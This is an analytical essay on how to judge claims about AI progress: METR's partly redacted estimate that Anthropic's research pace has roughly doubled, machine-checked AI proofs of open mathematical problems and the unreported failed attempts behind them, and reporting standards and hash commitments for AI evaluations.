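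The estimate of 1.4 uses models from all developers. METR gives two possible reasons it is lower. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later growth look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores could distort the combined trend and 1.4 would be a poor guide to Anthropic's own pace.

It is hard to choose between these explanations using public data. Anthropic's old rate of about 15 points a year doesn't look slow beside the 14 points that Epoch AI measured for the best models in the field, although the scales differ. But OpenAI reported only 16.4 points a year on its own index over roughly the period in which Anthropic gained 29. Either Anthropic has been improving much faster than a close rival, or its index gives more points than OpenAI's for the same recent progress. A doubling on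 the AECI is therefore weak evidence that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, falls almost entirely after an earlier speed-up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the field's rate of progress rose by 90% in April 2024, about when reasoning models appeared. This makes a second doubling more impressive. However, if Anthropic benefited from reasoning models later than its rivals did, part of its recent speed-up could be a delayed version of theirs.

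METR warns that its estimate could be too high or too low, according to the summary of its report, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. It may be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It may be too low because some growth rates have risen further very recently, or because the AECI has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects.

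### How unreleased models change the trend

Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 reported a speed-up of 1.7. Infobae reports that METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express identifies three of these as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

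The change from 1.7 to 1.9 looks small, but the unreleased models also affect what kind of speed-up the data show. From the public models alone, a reader could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump in April 2026 and that the underlying pace had not changed. Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, seemed to support this view because it was back within error of Anthropic's old trend.

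A one-time jump and a lasting change of pace look the same at first. Suppose the old rate is 15 points a year and a new model lands 8 points above the old line. If this was a one-time jump, a comparable model six months later should still be about 8 points above the line. If the pace also doubled, it should be 15.5 points above. Only results from later models can show which happened, and in October 2026 some of the most informative models were still internal to Anthropic. METR found that those internal models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump.

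The choice of break date can have an even larger effect. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it estimated a speed-up of 1.86 with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 with the break at Opus 4.6, which was released just over two months later. The later date leaves little data to fit except the jump to Mythos Preview itself, so the larger number was a poor guide to the following months.

In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), an outside reader on LessWrong redrew METR's graph with help from Claude Opus 5.5, fitting both a jump and a change of pace. Allowing for a jump at Mythos Preview reduced the later speed-up to a factor of 1.63, and starting the faster trend ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview gave 1.69. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old rate. The error bars are wide enough that this pattern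 could be noise.

These fits suggest that there was some acceleration even if Mythos Preview was partly a one-off. But the unreleased models may add less information than their number implies. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share dates with public models, and dprkay thinks they are different versions of the same underlying models. If so, METR has several measurements of one advance, and an unusual result for one version probably affects the others.

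METR plotted each unreleased model at the date it became available to most Anthropic employees. This is sensible, but it could bias the trend if analysts date other models by their public release. Suppose two models became available internally 12 months apart and differ by 15 points. If analysts plot the older one at its public release date, two months after employees got it, the gap shrinks to 10 months and progress appears to be 18 points a year instead of 15.

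Faster progress also widens the gap between Anthropic's best internal model and what outsiders can see, even if the release delay stays the same. A three-month delay amounted to about 4 points of progress at the old rate, and amounts to about 7 at the new rate of 29 points a year.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up. If the pace has doubled, AI would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, and other changes would account for the rest. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, but calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it.

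The timing makes this conclusion difficult to check. METR places the break in October 2025, when its trial of software developers was finding only modest time savings from AI, though these were probably understated. METR accepts that other factors played a large role in late 2025. For AI to explain most of the speed-up a year later, its contribution must have grown while that of the other factors shrank. That could well have happened, because the models improved a lot over the year. But most of the evidence that would let outsiders confirm this shift is redacted.

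Some of the published interviews point to other explanations. Of the 11 quoted researchers dprkay counts, two mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher's favoured explanation appears in the report only as "[redacted non-AI factor]". One researcher's opinion doesn't overturn METR's conclusion, but the redaction prevents readers from assessing a serious alternative.

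Other interviews support METR's assessment. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. METR found that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though staff described early signs of such contributions.

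Cotra checks the explanation by working out how much faster researchers would have to be. Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate and the total pace doubles, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. For example, if each used to contribute 1 unit of progress, doubling the total from 2 units to 4 means algorithms must contribute 3.

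Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithmic progress. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a gain of 2 to 3 times in algorithms, which requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the labour estimate to about 10 times.

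This is close to the 12-fold productivity gain in Anthropic's Slack polls, which looked like far more than a doubling would need under Greenblatt's formula. But the match is weak support, because the polls are unreliable and modest changes to Cotra's assumptions would give a very different answer. The calculation is more useful for showing how large a gain in researchers' labour a doubling would require. Anyone who finds a tenfold gain implausible has a reason to doubt that AI caused most of the speed-up, or that the speed-up was so large.

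### The August risk report and the securities filing

Anthropic had already said in its public August 2026 risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

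The public statement was literally consistent with an estimate of 1.97, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2. A reader who knew only that the speed-up was significant and below 2 might reasonably have guessed 1.5. The statement also implied too much certainty. If the estimate was 1.97 with a standard error of 0.3, there was a 46% chance the true figure was above 2. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance, but not to near zero. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

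KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This is an unusually clear example of how selective disclosure can mislead, because an outsider read both the public and private versions. Without the private version, nobody could have shown that the public wording was misleading.

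A factor of 2 also matters under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models. According to Cotra's summary, the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI automation is a plausible cause. Estimates of "less than 2" and "about 2" can therefore lead to different decisions even when they rest on the same evidence.

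METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed low catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. After reading METR's main assessment, Cotra concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed it.

METR's ratio of 1.9 does not by itself show whether the policy's conditions are met. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR compares it with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic sustained a faster rate before then, the ratio under the policy would be lower. But the policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause, which is easier to establish than METR's estimate of 80%.

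In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The amended filing therefore confirms that Anthropic takes the acceleration seriously, but not that it agrees with METR's estimate for October.

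The filing still deserves more weight than a launch announcement, because US law makes a company liable to investors for false statements in such a document. This liability works a little like the warranties in Grossman's theory, which are expensive for sellers of bad products. It is a weaker check on expectations about future models, since an honest forecast can still be wrong. Anthropic also had mixed incentives, because fast progress could attract investors, but telling them about meeting a safety threshold means disclosing a risk.

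### Anthropic's reasons for the redactions

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions on the day METR published. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers METR worries about.

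METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it. The explanation is a good reason to withhold a description of a training method, but a weaker one to withhold a broad summary of how much a group of methods contributed. Even a summary could help rivals decide where to look, however. Readers cannot tell a redaction made for safety from one made for commercial advantage.

Anthropic agreed to different terms for another project in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic gave six METR staff access to its internal systems broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. The staff can publish assessments without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six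 METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

These categories are much narrower than "any non-public information". If they had applied to the November report, Anthropic might have had to leave in some of the forecasts or estimates of algorithmic progress that it removed. McCandlish said the two projects were separate, so it is not yet clear whether the new terms will lead to more detailed publications on the pace of research.

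McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress "in the coming weeks". It could help a lot if it included dated AECI scores, the effect of different break dates, and a range for AI's contribution. It is less likely to reveal what caused the speed-up, since Anthropic had just explained why it wanted to keep that secret.

Zvi would have preferred fewer redactions but thought they were worth accepting to get the report at all. He also supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the full version. Giving a second evaluator the same access would be less confrontational. If that evaluator independently reached the same conclusions, readers would have less reason to worry about METR's interpretation, though both evaluators could still be wrong if Anthropic's data were wrong.

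### How much weight METR's judgement deserves

A reader who can't see the evidence has to judge how likely METR would be to reach its conclusion if it were false. Suppose the reader initially thinks there is a 25% chance that AI is the main cause of a large speed-up at Anthropic. They also think METR would report this 70% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The report is then 3.5 times as likely if the claim is true, so it should raise the reader's probability to 54%.

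If readers think METR is more easily misled and would make the same report 35% of the time when the claim was false, they should raise their probability that the claim is true to only 40%. The number of hidden pages matters only if it changes these error rates. Readers shouldn't raise their probability again when ten commentators repeat METR's conclusion, unless those commentators have evidence of their own.

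There are several reasons to think METR's error rate is fairly low. One is that METR expected a different result before it saw the data, and people are more convincing when private evidence changes their minds than when it confirms their predictions. METR's report explains that a clear speed-up would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on growing computing power. Zvi notes that Greenblatt had also expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

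METR has also criticised Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and in November it found that the August report understated the acceleration. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. That would give it a reason to soften its criticism of the redactions, but no obvious reason to exaggerate the acceleration.

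Some caution is warranted because METR depended on Anthropic for the data and worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who both collected data and helped with the analysis. If those two misunderstood something, METR could easily have repeated the mistake. Also, one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic during this period, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague with no such conflict to review that person's work, which seems a reasonable safeguard.

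The team also disagreed about the estimate of a doubling, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR attributes the estimate to most of the staff on the project. Readers don't know how many dissented or whether the dissenters thought it was too high or too low.

METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Zvi reads the report as implying that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. He may be right about AI's role in the acceleration, but the published numbers give little sign that he is right about the overall pace. METR judges that progress has sped up by a factor of about 2, almost the same as the 1.9 from the public analysis. Its plausible range of 1.3 to 3 is slightly wider than the public analysis's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It seems METR would have reached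 a similar estimate from the AECI without the hidden evidence, much of which it says had several plausible interpretations.

So a reader who accepts that Anthropic reported its scores honestly can believe in a substantial speed-up on well-specified tasks without taking much else on trust. I would put less weight on the factor of 2, because some modelling choices give 1.4 or less. The claim that AI caused most of the speed-up depends much more on trusting METR. The finding of no major bottleneck is weaker still, because METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it learned more and says it is not confident in its current one.

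Future releases will allow a rough test of the pace. If Anthropic keeps gaining 29 points a year, its best model should score about 14 points higher after a year than it would have at the old rate. Epoch AI's range for a single model can be about 7 points wide, as it was for Gemini 3 Pro, so six months of releases may not be enough to tell the two rates apart, but a year of releases probably would be. The test would work best if Anthropic also published when its staff first got each model.

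## Machine-checked proofs and the attempts behind them

Readers of METR's report on Anthropic had to trust METR because they could not see most of the evidence. Anyone can run the check on a computer-checked proof, even if the model that found it is unreleased, so readers don't have to take anyone's word that the proof is correct. But a list of solved problems doesn't show how many others the model failed to solve, and AI companies have often left that number out.

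### What a proof checker establishes

A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from definitions, earlier results or stated assumptions. Most AI companies use one called Lean. The theorem and its proof are written in Lean's language, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step passes. The number of failed attempts doesn't affect whether an accepted proof is valid, so the file-drawer problem can't make a false theorem true, though it can make a useless training method look effective.

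OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of a 1979 conjecture, with Lean versions, on 23 November 2026, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The conjecture, by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 grid, each has more than six billion terms.

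Mathematicians have a shortcut for computing the determinant of an n × n grid of numbers. The number of steps grows polynomially with n, meaning no faster than some fixed power such as n³. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut using only addition and multiplication. This is equivalent to VP ≠ VNP, where VP is the class of formulas that are easy to compute in this sense and VNP is a class that contains VP and the permanent.

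Anthropic's model proved that computing the permanent takes at least

2^(c(log n)^(4/3))

operations for large n, where c is a positive constant. A power n^k can be written as 2^(k log n), and however large k is, (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k log n. "Eventually" can be a long way off. If c is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the bound overtakes n³ only for grids with more than 134 million rows.

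Anthropic's proof passed three independently written checkers, so a bug in Lean is unlikely to explain its success. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports, quoting Anthropic's documentation, that no human mathematician had checked the proof. This gap is less serious for a Lean proof than for an ordinary 70-page paper, because mathematicians need to read only the formal statement, its definitions and its assumptions, not the argument.

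Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show how important the theorem is. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), complexity theorist Lance Fortnow calls this theorem the field's most important result of the year so far, but he thinks the related and more famous P versus NP problem remains far out of reach. Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, responded to the same run of results by saying that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far away.

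### Proving the wrong theorem

A small mistake in translating a problem into Lean can change the problem. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the translator forgets "greater than 2", an AI can correctly disprove the formal statement by pointing out that 2 is not the sum of two primes. Lean will accept the disproof, but the actual conjecture will still be neither proved nor disproved.

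Left to Solve, a website that lets people put their AI agents to work on open problems, reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in late November. Tom's Guide found in *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* that the site's activity page included valid proofs of wrongly stated problems. The site puts these proofs in a separate category, along with results that mathematicians already knew.

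The risk depends more on the statement than on the length of the proof. In October OpenAI published a 199-page proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that the theorem's formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard Lean library's definition of the central function, leaving little room for error or rigging.

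The claimed proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory was much harder to check. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, but nobody had shown that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Showing this is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, still open, is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI announced on 26 October that an unreleased model had proved the existence half, and a committee of five outside physicists examined the work.

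Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, write that a computer settles whether the proof is valid, so the hard question was whether "the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which OpenAI's submission passed, so the result held up. But someone who had only run Lean on the original theorem would have accepted a claim that the theorem did not fully support.

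The physicist and blogger Peter Woit still objects. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he quotes the official prize description, under which a weak form of existence doesn't count unless the solver also establishes further properties of the theory, and argues that OpenAI proved only the weak form. Arthur Jaffe, who co-wrote that description, sat on the committee, so the committee presumably knew about the rule, but it did not answer the objection in its statement. Both sides can accept that the theorem is true, since the dispute is over whether it counts as solving half of the prize problem.

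### Who deserves the credit

The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the proof. This omission matters both for fairness and for judging what the proof shows about AI. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* traces the techniques to Tadeusz Balaban, a mathematical physicist who developed them in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who wrote the prize description with Jaffe, told Mint that Balaban's programme was very complicated but had no obvious insurmountable obstacles, and that ten people like Balaban could have finished it by the 1990s.

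If Witten is right, the proof is strong evidence that AI can complete a huge, intricate plan made by humans, and weaker evidence that it can devise one. Witten guesses that a solution to the mass gap problem is "pretty far off", because there is no comparable work to build on.

Outsiders had trouble judging this at first because the committee published about a million lines of Lean code in November but held back the 1,147-page explanation in ordinary mathematical language until the 25th. Without the explanation, it is hard to see which ideas are new. The secrecy was not very effective, since Woit reports that within hours of getting the code, other groups began using AI agents to reconstruct an explanation.

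Credit is harder to settle when the earlier work is unpublished. After OpenAI announced in September that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium Prize problem, an academic suggested the model might have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Rechecking the proof would not settle the dispute, because borrowing an argument does not make it invalid.

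### From the 2025 Olympiad to the missing failures

The problem of undisclosed attempts arose before AI was proving famous conjectures. In July 2025 OpenAI and then Google DeepMind announced that unreleased models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. In a separate test on the same problems, the best public models had produced no completely correct solution.

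Part of that gap may have come from how the companies ran their models. Today Headline's *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad* explains that models often write several solutions and pick the best, as if several students worked separately and handed in only their strongest answer. The mathematician Terence Tao, a former Olympiad gold medallist, cautioned that what AI can do depends on how it is tested. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation could not validate the methods, including how much computing power was used and whether humans were involved, or confirm that the results could be reproduced.

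Later results left no doubt that AI can solve problems at that level, but the companies kept the same disclosure habits when they moved on to research mathematics. Around the start of August 2026, OpenAI published ten results on problems where no one had made progress on the main questions for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them.

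Even the cost of the successes was unclear. In an announcement quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI put the cost of the tokens needed to solve "these problems" at roughly $2,000. Willison reads this as the price of each solution, but it could also mean all ten together. The figure also leaves out the time people then spent working with the model to turn its arguments into papers.

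Suppose that each attempt cost $2,000 whether or not it succeeded. Ten solutions would then mean very different things depending on how many problems OpenAI tried:

| Problems tried | Success rate | 95% confidence interval | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 83% | 52% to 98% | $2,400 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.5% to 1.8% | $200,000 |

The ten proofs are equally valid however many problems the model attempted, and they show that it can solve at least some problems that experts had failed to solve for years. But a mathematician with a similar problem should expect the model to solve it only if most of the attempts succeeded. In a comment on the newsletter Understanding AI, one writer guessed that OpenAI had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried, which would mean at least 200 attempts. That figure is only a guess, though OpenAI's Noam Brown had mentioned unsuccessful attempts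 on other problems, including Millennium Prize problems.

### 372 out of about 4,000

For its next big release, OpenAI did disclose how many problems it had tried. On 6 October it published 722 papers on 372 open problems and said it had given its model about 4,000, a success rate of 9.3%. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI considered 63% of the 372 fully solved, which makes the rate for complete solutions about 6%.

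Without knowing how many problems OpenAI tried in August, readers can't tell whether this was an improvement. If it tried 1,000 to get its ten August results, the success rate rose from 1% to 9%. If it tried 12, the rate fell from 83% to 9%, probably because the new list was harder or less carefully chosen. The number of solutions is still impressive. AI took ten months to do what Tao had predicted for the next few years. He told Live Science in December 2025, in *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, that AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures and that a few of the ones it solved might be high-profile.

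OpenAI did not say which problems the model failed to solve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), so outsiders can't work out the success rate by field or difficulty. But the totals allow a rough comparison between famous problems and the rest. The 372 problems include 90 from a list of the top 500 open problems, as ranked by AI models. Even if OpenAI tried all 500, the model made progress on at least 18% of the listed problems it tried, compared with at most about 8% of the others. Famous problems therefore seem to make up a substantial part of the release. The higher rate may mean that fame is a poor guide to how hard a problem is for AI, or that famous problems offer more special cases to solve.

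Lean certificates covered 42% of the results according to Leech and colleagues, or 34% (127 problems) according to Hindustan Times. Zvi (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI soon withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean proofs. OpenAI also repaired 14 others, which is normal for mathematics at this level.

The average solution took the equivalent of three hours of computing on OpenAI's public models, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost the same, each success cost nearly 11 times as much, about $1,100 to $11,000, which is still cheap for a research result. But the average doesn't apply to the most celebrated result in the release, the weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which OpenAI said did not come from its standard procedure. The Navier–Stokes effort in September used millions of dollars' worth of computing.

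Human help also varied a lot. Most of the October results came from a single prompt, which told the model to resolve the problem even if it was "open". Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked closely with Claude on the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in November. In a news report reposted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Both count as AI mathematics, but only the single-prompt method shows what a model can do without further human help. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the October proofs, with condensed summaries of the model's attempts.

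### Letting someone else choose the problems

One way to get around the missing failures is to take a list of problems that the AI companies did not choose and count how many anyone has solved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 were resolved in the six months before the analysis came out in early December. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four.

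A company can't improve this count by not reporting its failures, because every unsolved problem stays on the list. The analysis also tests the suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which can be easier than proving a general statement. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The count doesn't measure how reliable a model is, because several companies may have tried each problem many times and djbinder includes results by people who had heavy AI assistance. The comparison with earlier decades is rougher than the count of 32. A problem solved in 1995 had less time to collect mentions as an open problem, so a ranking by mentions could leave out some past successes. But correcting for this would have to raise the old rate enormously to change the conclusion, since fewer than 32 solutions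 in 34 years is less than one a year and the recent rate is equivalent to 64 a year.

Other lists give slower or less clear results. In August, just after OpenAI published its ten solutions, AI had solved only three of the 50 problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, and mostly less interesting ones. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), published the same month, uses several older lists, including Hilbert's and Smale's, but calls this a crude metric. Results also depend on how accurately a list is maintained. On a website that tracks the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, 111 changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that mathematicians had solved some of them years before the site recorded the solutions.

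### Fixing the test in advance

In early 2026, a group of mathematicians launched a challenge named First Proof. They published ten questions from their own research that they had already answered, but whose answers they had not made public. They posted the answers encrypted and released the key shortly afterward. AI developers could not have trained on the answers, and the number of questions was public from the start.

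In June, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade answers to a second batch of ten problems. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that seven of the ten got a passing grade across four AI systems. Human graders are slower than Lean, but they can tell whether an answer addresses the question the mathematicians meant to ask.

The total of seven counts every problem that at least one of the four systems solved, so the best single system could have solved anywhere from two to all seven. Ten problems is also a small sample. Even if one system had solved seven, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from 35% to 93%.

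People had also already answered First Proof's questions, unlike the ones in djbinder's count. A high score shows that AI can do much of what research mathematicians do, while the Riemann hypothesis example shows that AI can help with problems nobody had solved. To measure the pace of progress, the organisers could give the same batch to older and newer models under the same conditions. Comparing scores across batches would be less reliable, because one set of ten questions may be harder than another.

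## Reporting standards and disclosure laws

Unlike the organisers of First Proof, few AI companies commit to their tests in advance. Researchers have written reporting standards that would fill in many of the missing details about methods and analysis. Three US states and the European Union have also passed laws that require large developers to disclose some of their results. Almost none of these measures would reveal how many other tests a company ran.

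### A checklist for tests of dangerous knowledge

STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew it up in *STREAM (ChemBio)* with advice from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 questions cover topics such as how the developer built and graded the test, how testers got the best performance out of the model, and what human experts scored. Some questions are alternatives, such as those for human and AI graders, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

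Under STREAM, a developer would state the exact version of the model it tested, which Meta failed to make clear when it advertised Llama 4 Maverick's Arena score. The developer would also give the number of runs, the margin of error and the results that would have changed its conclusion. These details would restore much of the missing method and analysis. But STREAM requires only one example question and answer from the raw results, and it does not cover tests that the developer left out of the report. It also grades the report rather than the test, so a poor test can score well if the developer describes it fully.

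*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) graded three model reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight were fully met by one or more. No single report came close to those totals. Even counting partly met criteria, the Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any one test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

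None of the reports met the other seven criteria. For example, none gave a sample question, a full account of how the testers prompted the model, or the results that would have led to a different conclusion. The researchers had all helped to write STREAM and accept that others might grade differently, but they sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections. The reports they chose were among the most detailed at the time, and some companies had published no report for their best model, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse.

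A missing detail in an evaluation report can matter a great deal for measuring progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which makes the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must pick every correct answer, and in that format o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have seen no progress between the two models, probably because they could no longer be distinguished in the easier format. OpenAI named the format it used but did not explain how that choice might affect the result. This was not concealment, since SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation.

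In the Gemini report, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts on the same six tests. The model beat the experts on three and plausibly matched them on the rest. One of the human scores came from a harder version of the test, which favors the model, but the comparison still gives a much better idea of what the model can do than a chart of Gemini models alone.

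Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but showed none of them, so readers could not tell whether the test required planning or only recalling facts. With so few questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points, so readers need the margin of error as well as a sample question.

### Evaluation Cards

STREAM is applied to one report at a time. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) instead built a public database of about 102,000 results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For each result, it shows who reported the score, which settings are missing and whether other reported scores differ. They give no grades because they want to make omissions visible without enforcing a standard.

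Few scores in the database come with enough detail for anyone to rerun the test. For 96.5% of results, at least one basic setting was missing, such as the temperature or the maximum answer length. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a model's result on the same benchmark, the developer's entries contained none of these settings and the outsider's contained 16.6% of them on average. Some of the gap may come from the database itself, which takes many of its entries from leaderboards and automatic converters and could miss settings that a developer described elsewhere.

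Scores from different sources can also rarely be compared, because only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. More than one organisation had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the database's 5% threshold. The threshold doesn't account for chance, which can produce gaps of that size on a small benchmark. Even so, a reader with only one source for a score should not assume that a second tester would have got the same number.

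The researchers also drafted a much longer checklist, based on 52 papers about evaluation practice. It includes the question that STREAM leaves out: "Was the evaluation run on any previous model versions and not reported?" Another item covers how the evaluator handles the risk of selective reporting. Honest answers would show how many versions were tested in total, which would have settled much of the argument over Meta's 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena.

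However, the database does not collect those answers. Reuel and colleagues limited it to items likely to appear in published documents, because earlier standards failed when they required too many new forms from evaluators. They leave decisions made before testing to separate registration systems. The database has a field for a link to a preregistered plan, but the field is blank for every benchmark.

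*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a separate proposal with a similar name, describes a short summary sheet that a developer would publish with its model. When the researchers filled one in for a small Qwen model, they could not find which measure, such as accuracy, was used for six of its 11 capability scores, and they found no safety results. They also want developers to publish a procedure for challenging a claim, with deadlines for replying. This could help when people realize only after publication that a missing detail matters.

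### What a published hash can prove

Registering a plan normally means publishing it, which a company may not want to do if the plan describes a secret test. The company can instead publish a hash of the plan, which commits it to the plan without revealing the contents. Reuel and colleagues mention this in their checklist as one way to support transparency when a company can't release everything.

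A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a widely used one, turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 beginning 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody has a practical way to make a different file that gives that string.

Suppose a company writes a plan in March to run 50 hacking tasks once each, with a budget of 2 million tokens per task, and to publish the score whatever it is. It posts only a hash of the plan. In June it publishes the plan and the score, and anyone can hash the plan and compare the result with the hash posted in March. If the two match, the company has not changed the number of tasks or the budget in the plan since then.

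The company should add a long string of random characters to the file before hashing it. Otherwise outsiders could guess the contents. If the file contained only a whole-number percentage score, for example, a rival could hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matched.

Hashes could also help outsiders measure progress inside a company. A company could post a hash of each unreleased model's test results when staff first get the model, and reveal the results a year later. Readers would have evidence that the scores existed when the hashes were posted, which would remove much of the uncertainty caused by release delays. They would still have to trust that the scores were accurate.

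A hash can't reveal a test that the company never registered. If the company registers one test and runs 19 others privately, the hash will still match and readers will learn nothing about the 19. The company could also run the test before writing the plan, since the hash proves only that the file existed by the date the hash was posted. Using questions that someone else releases after that date would prevent this.

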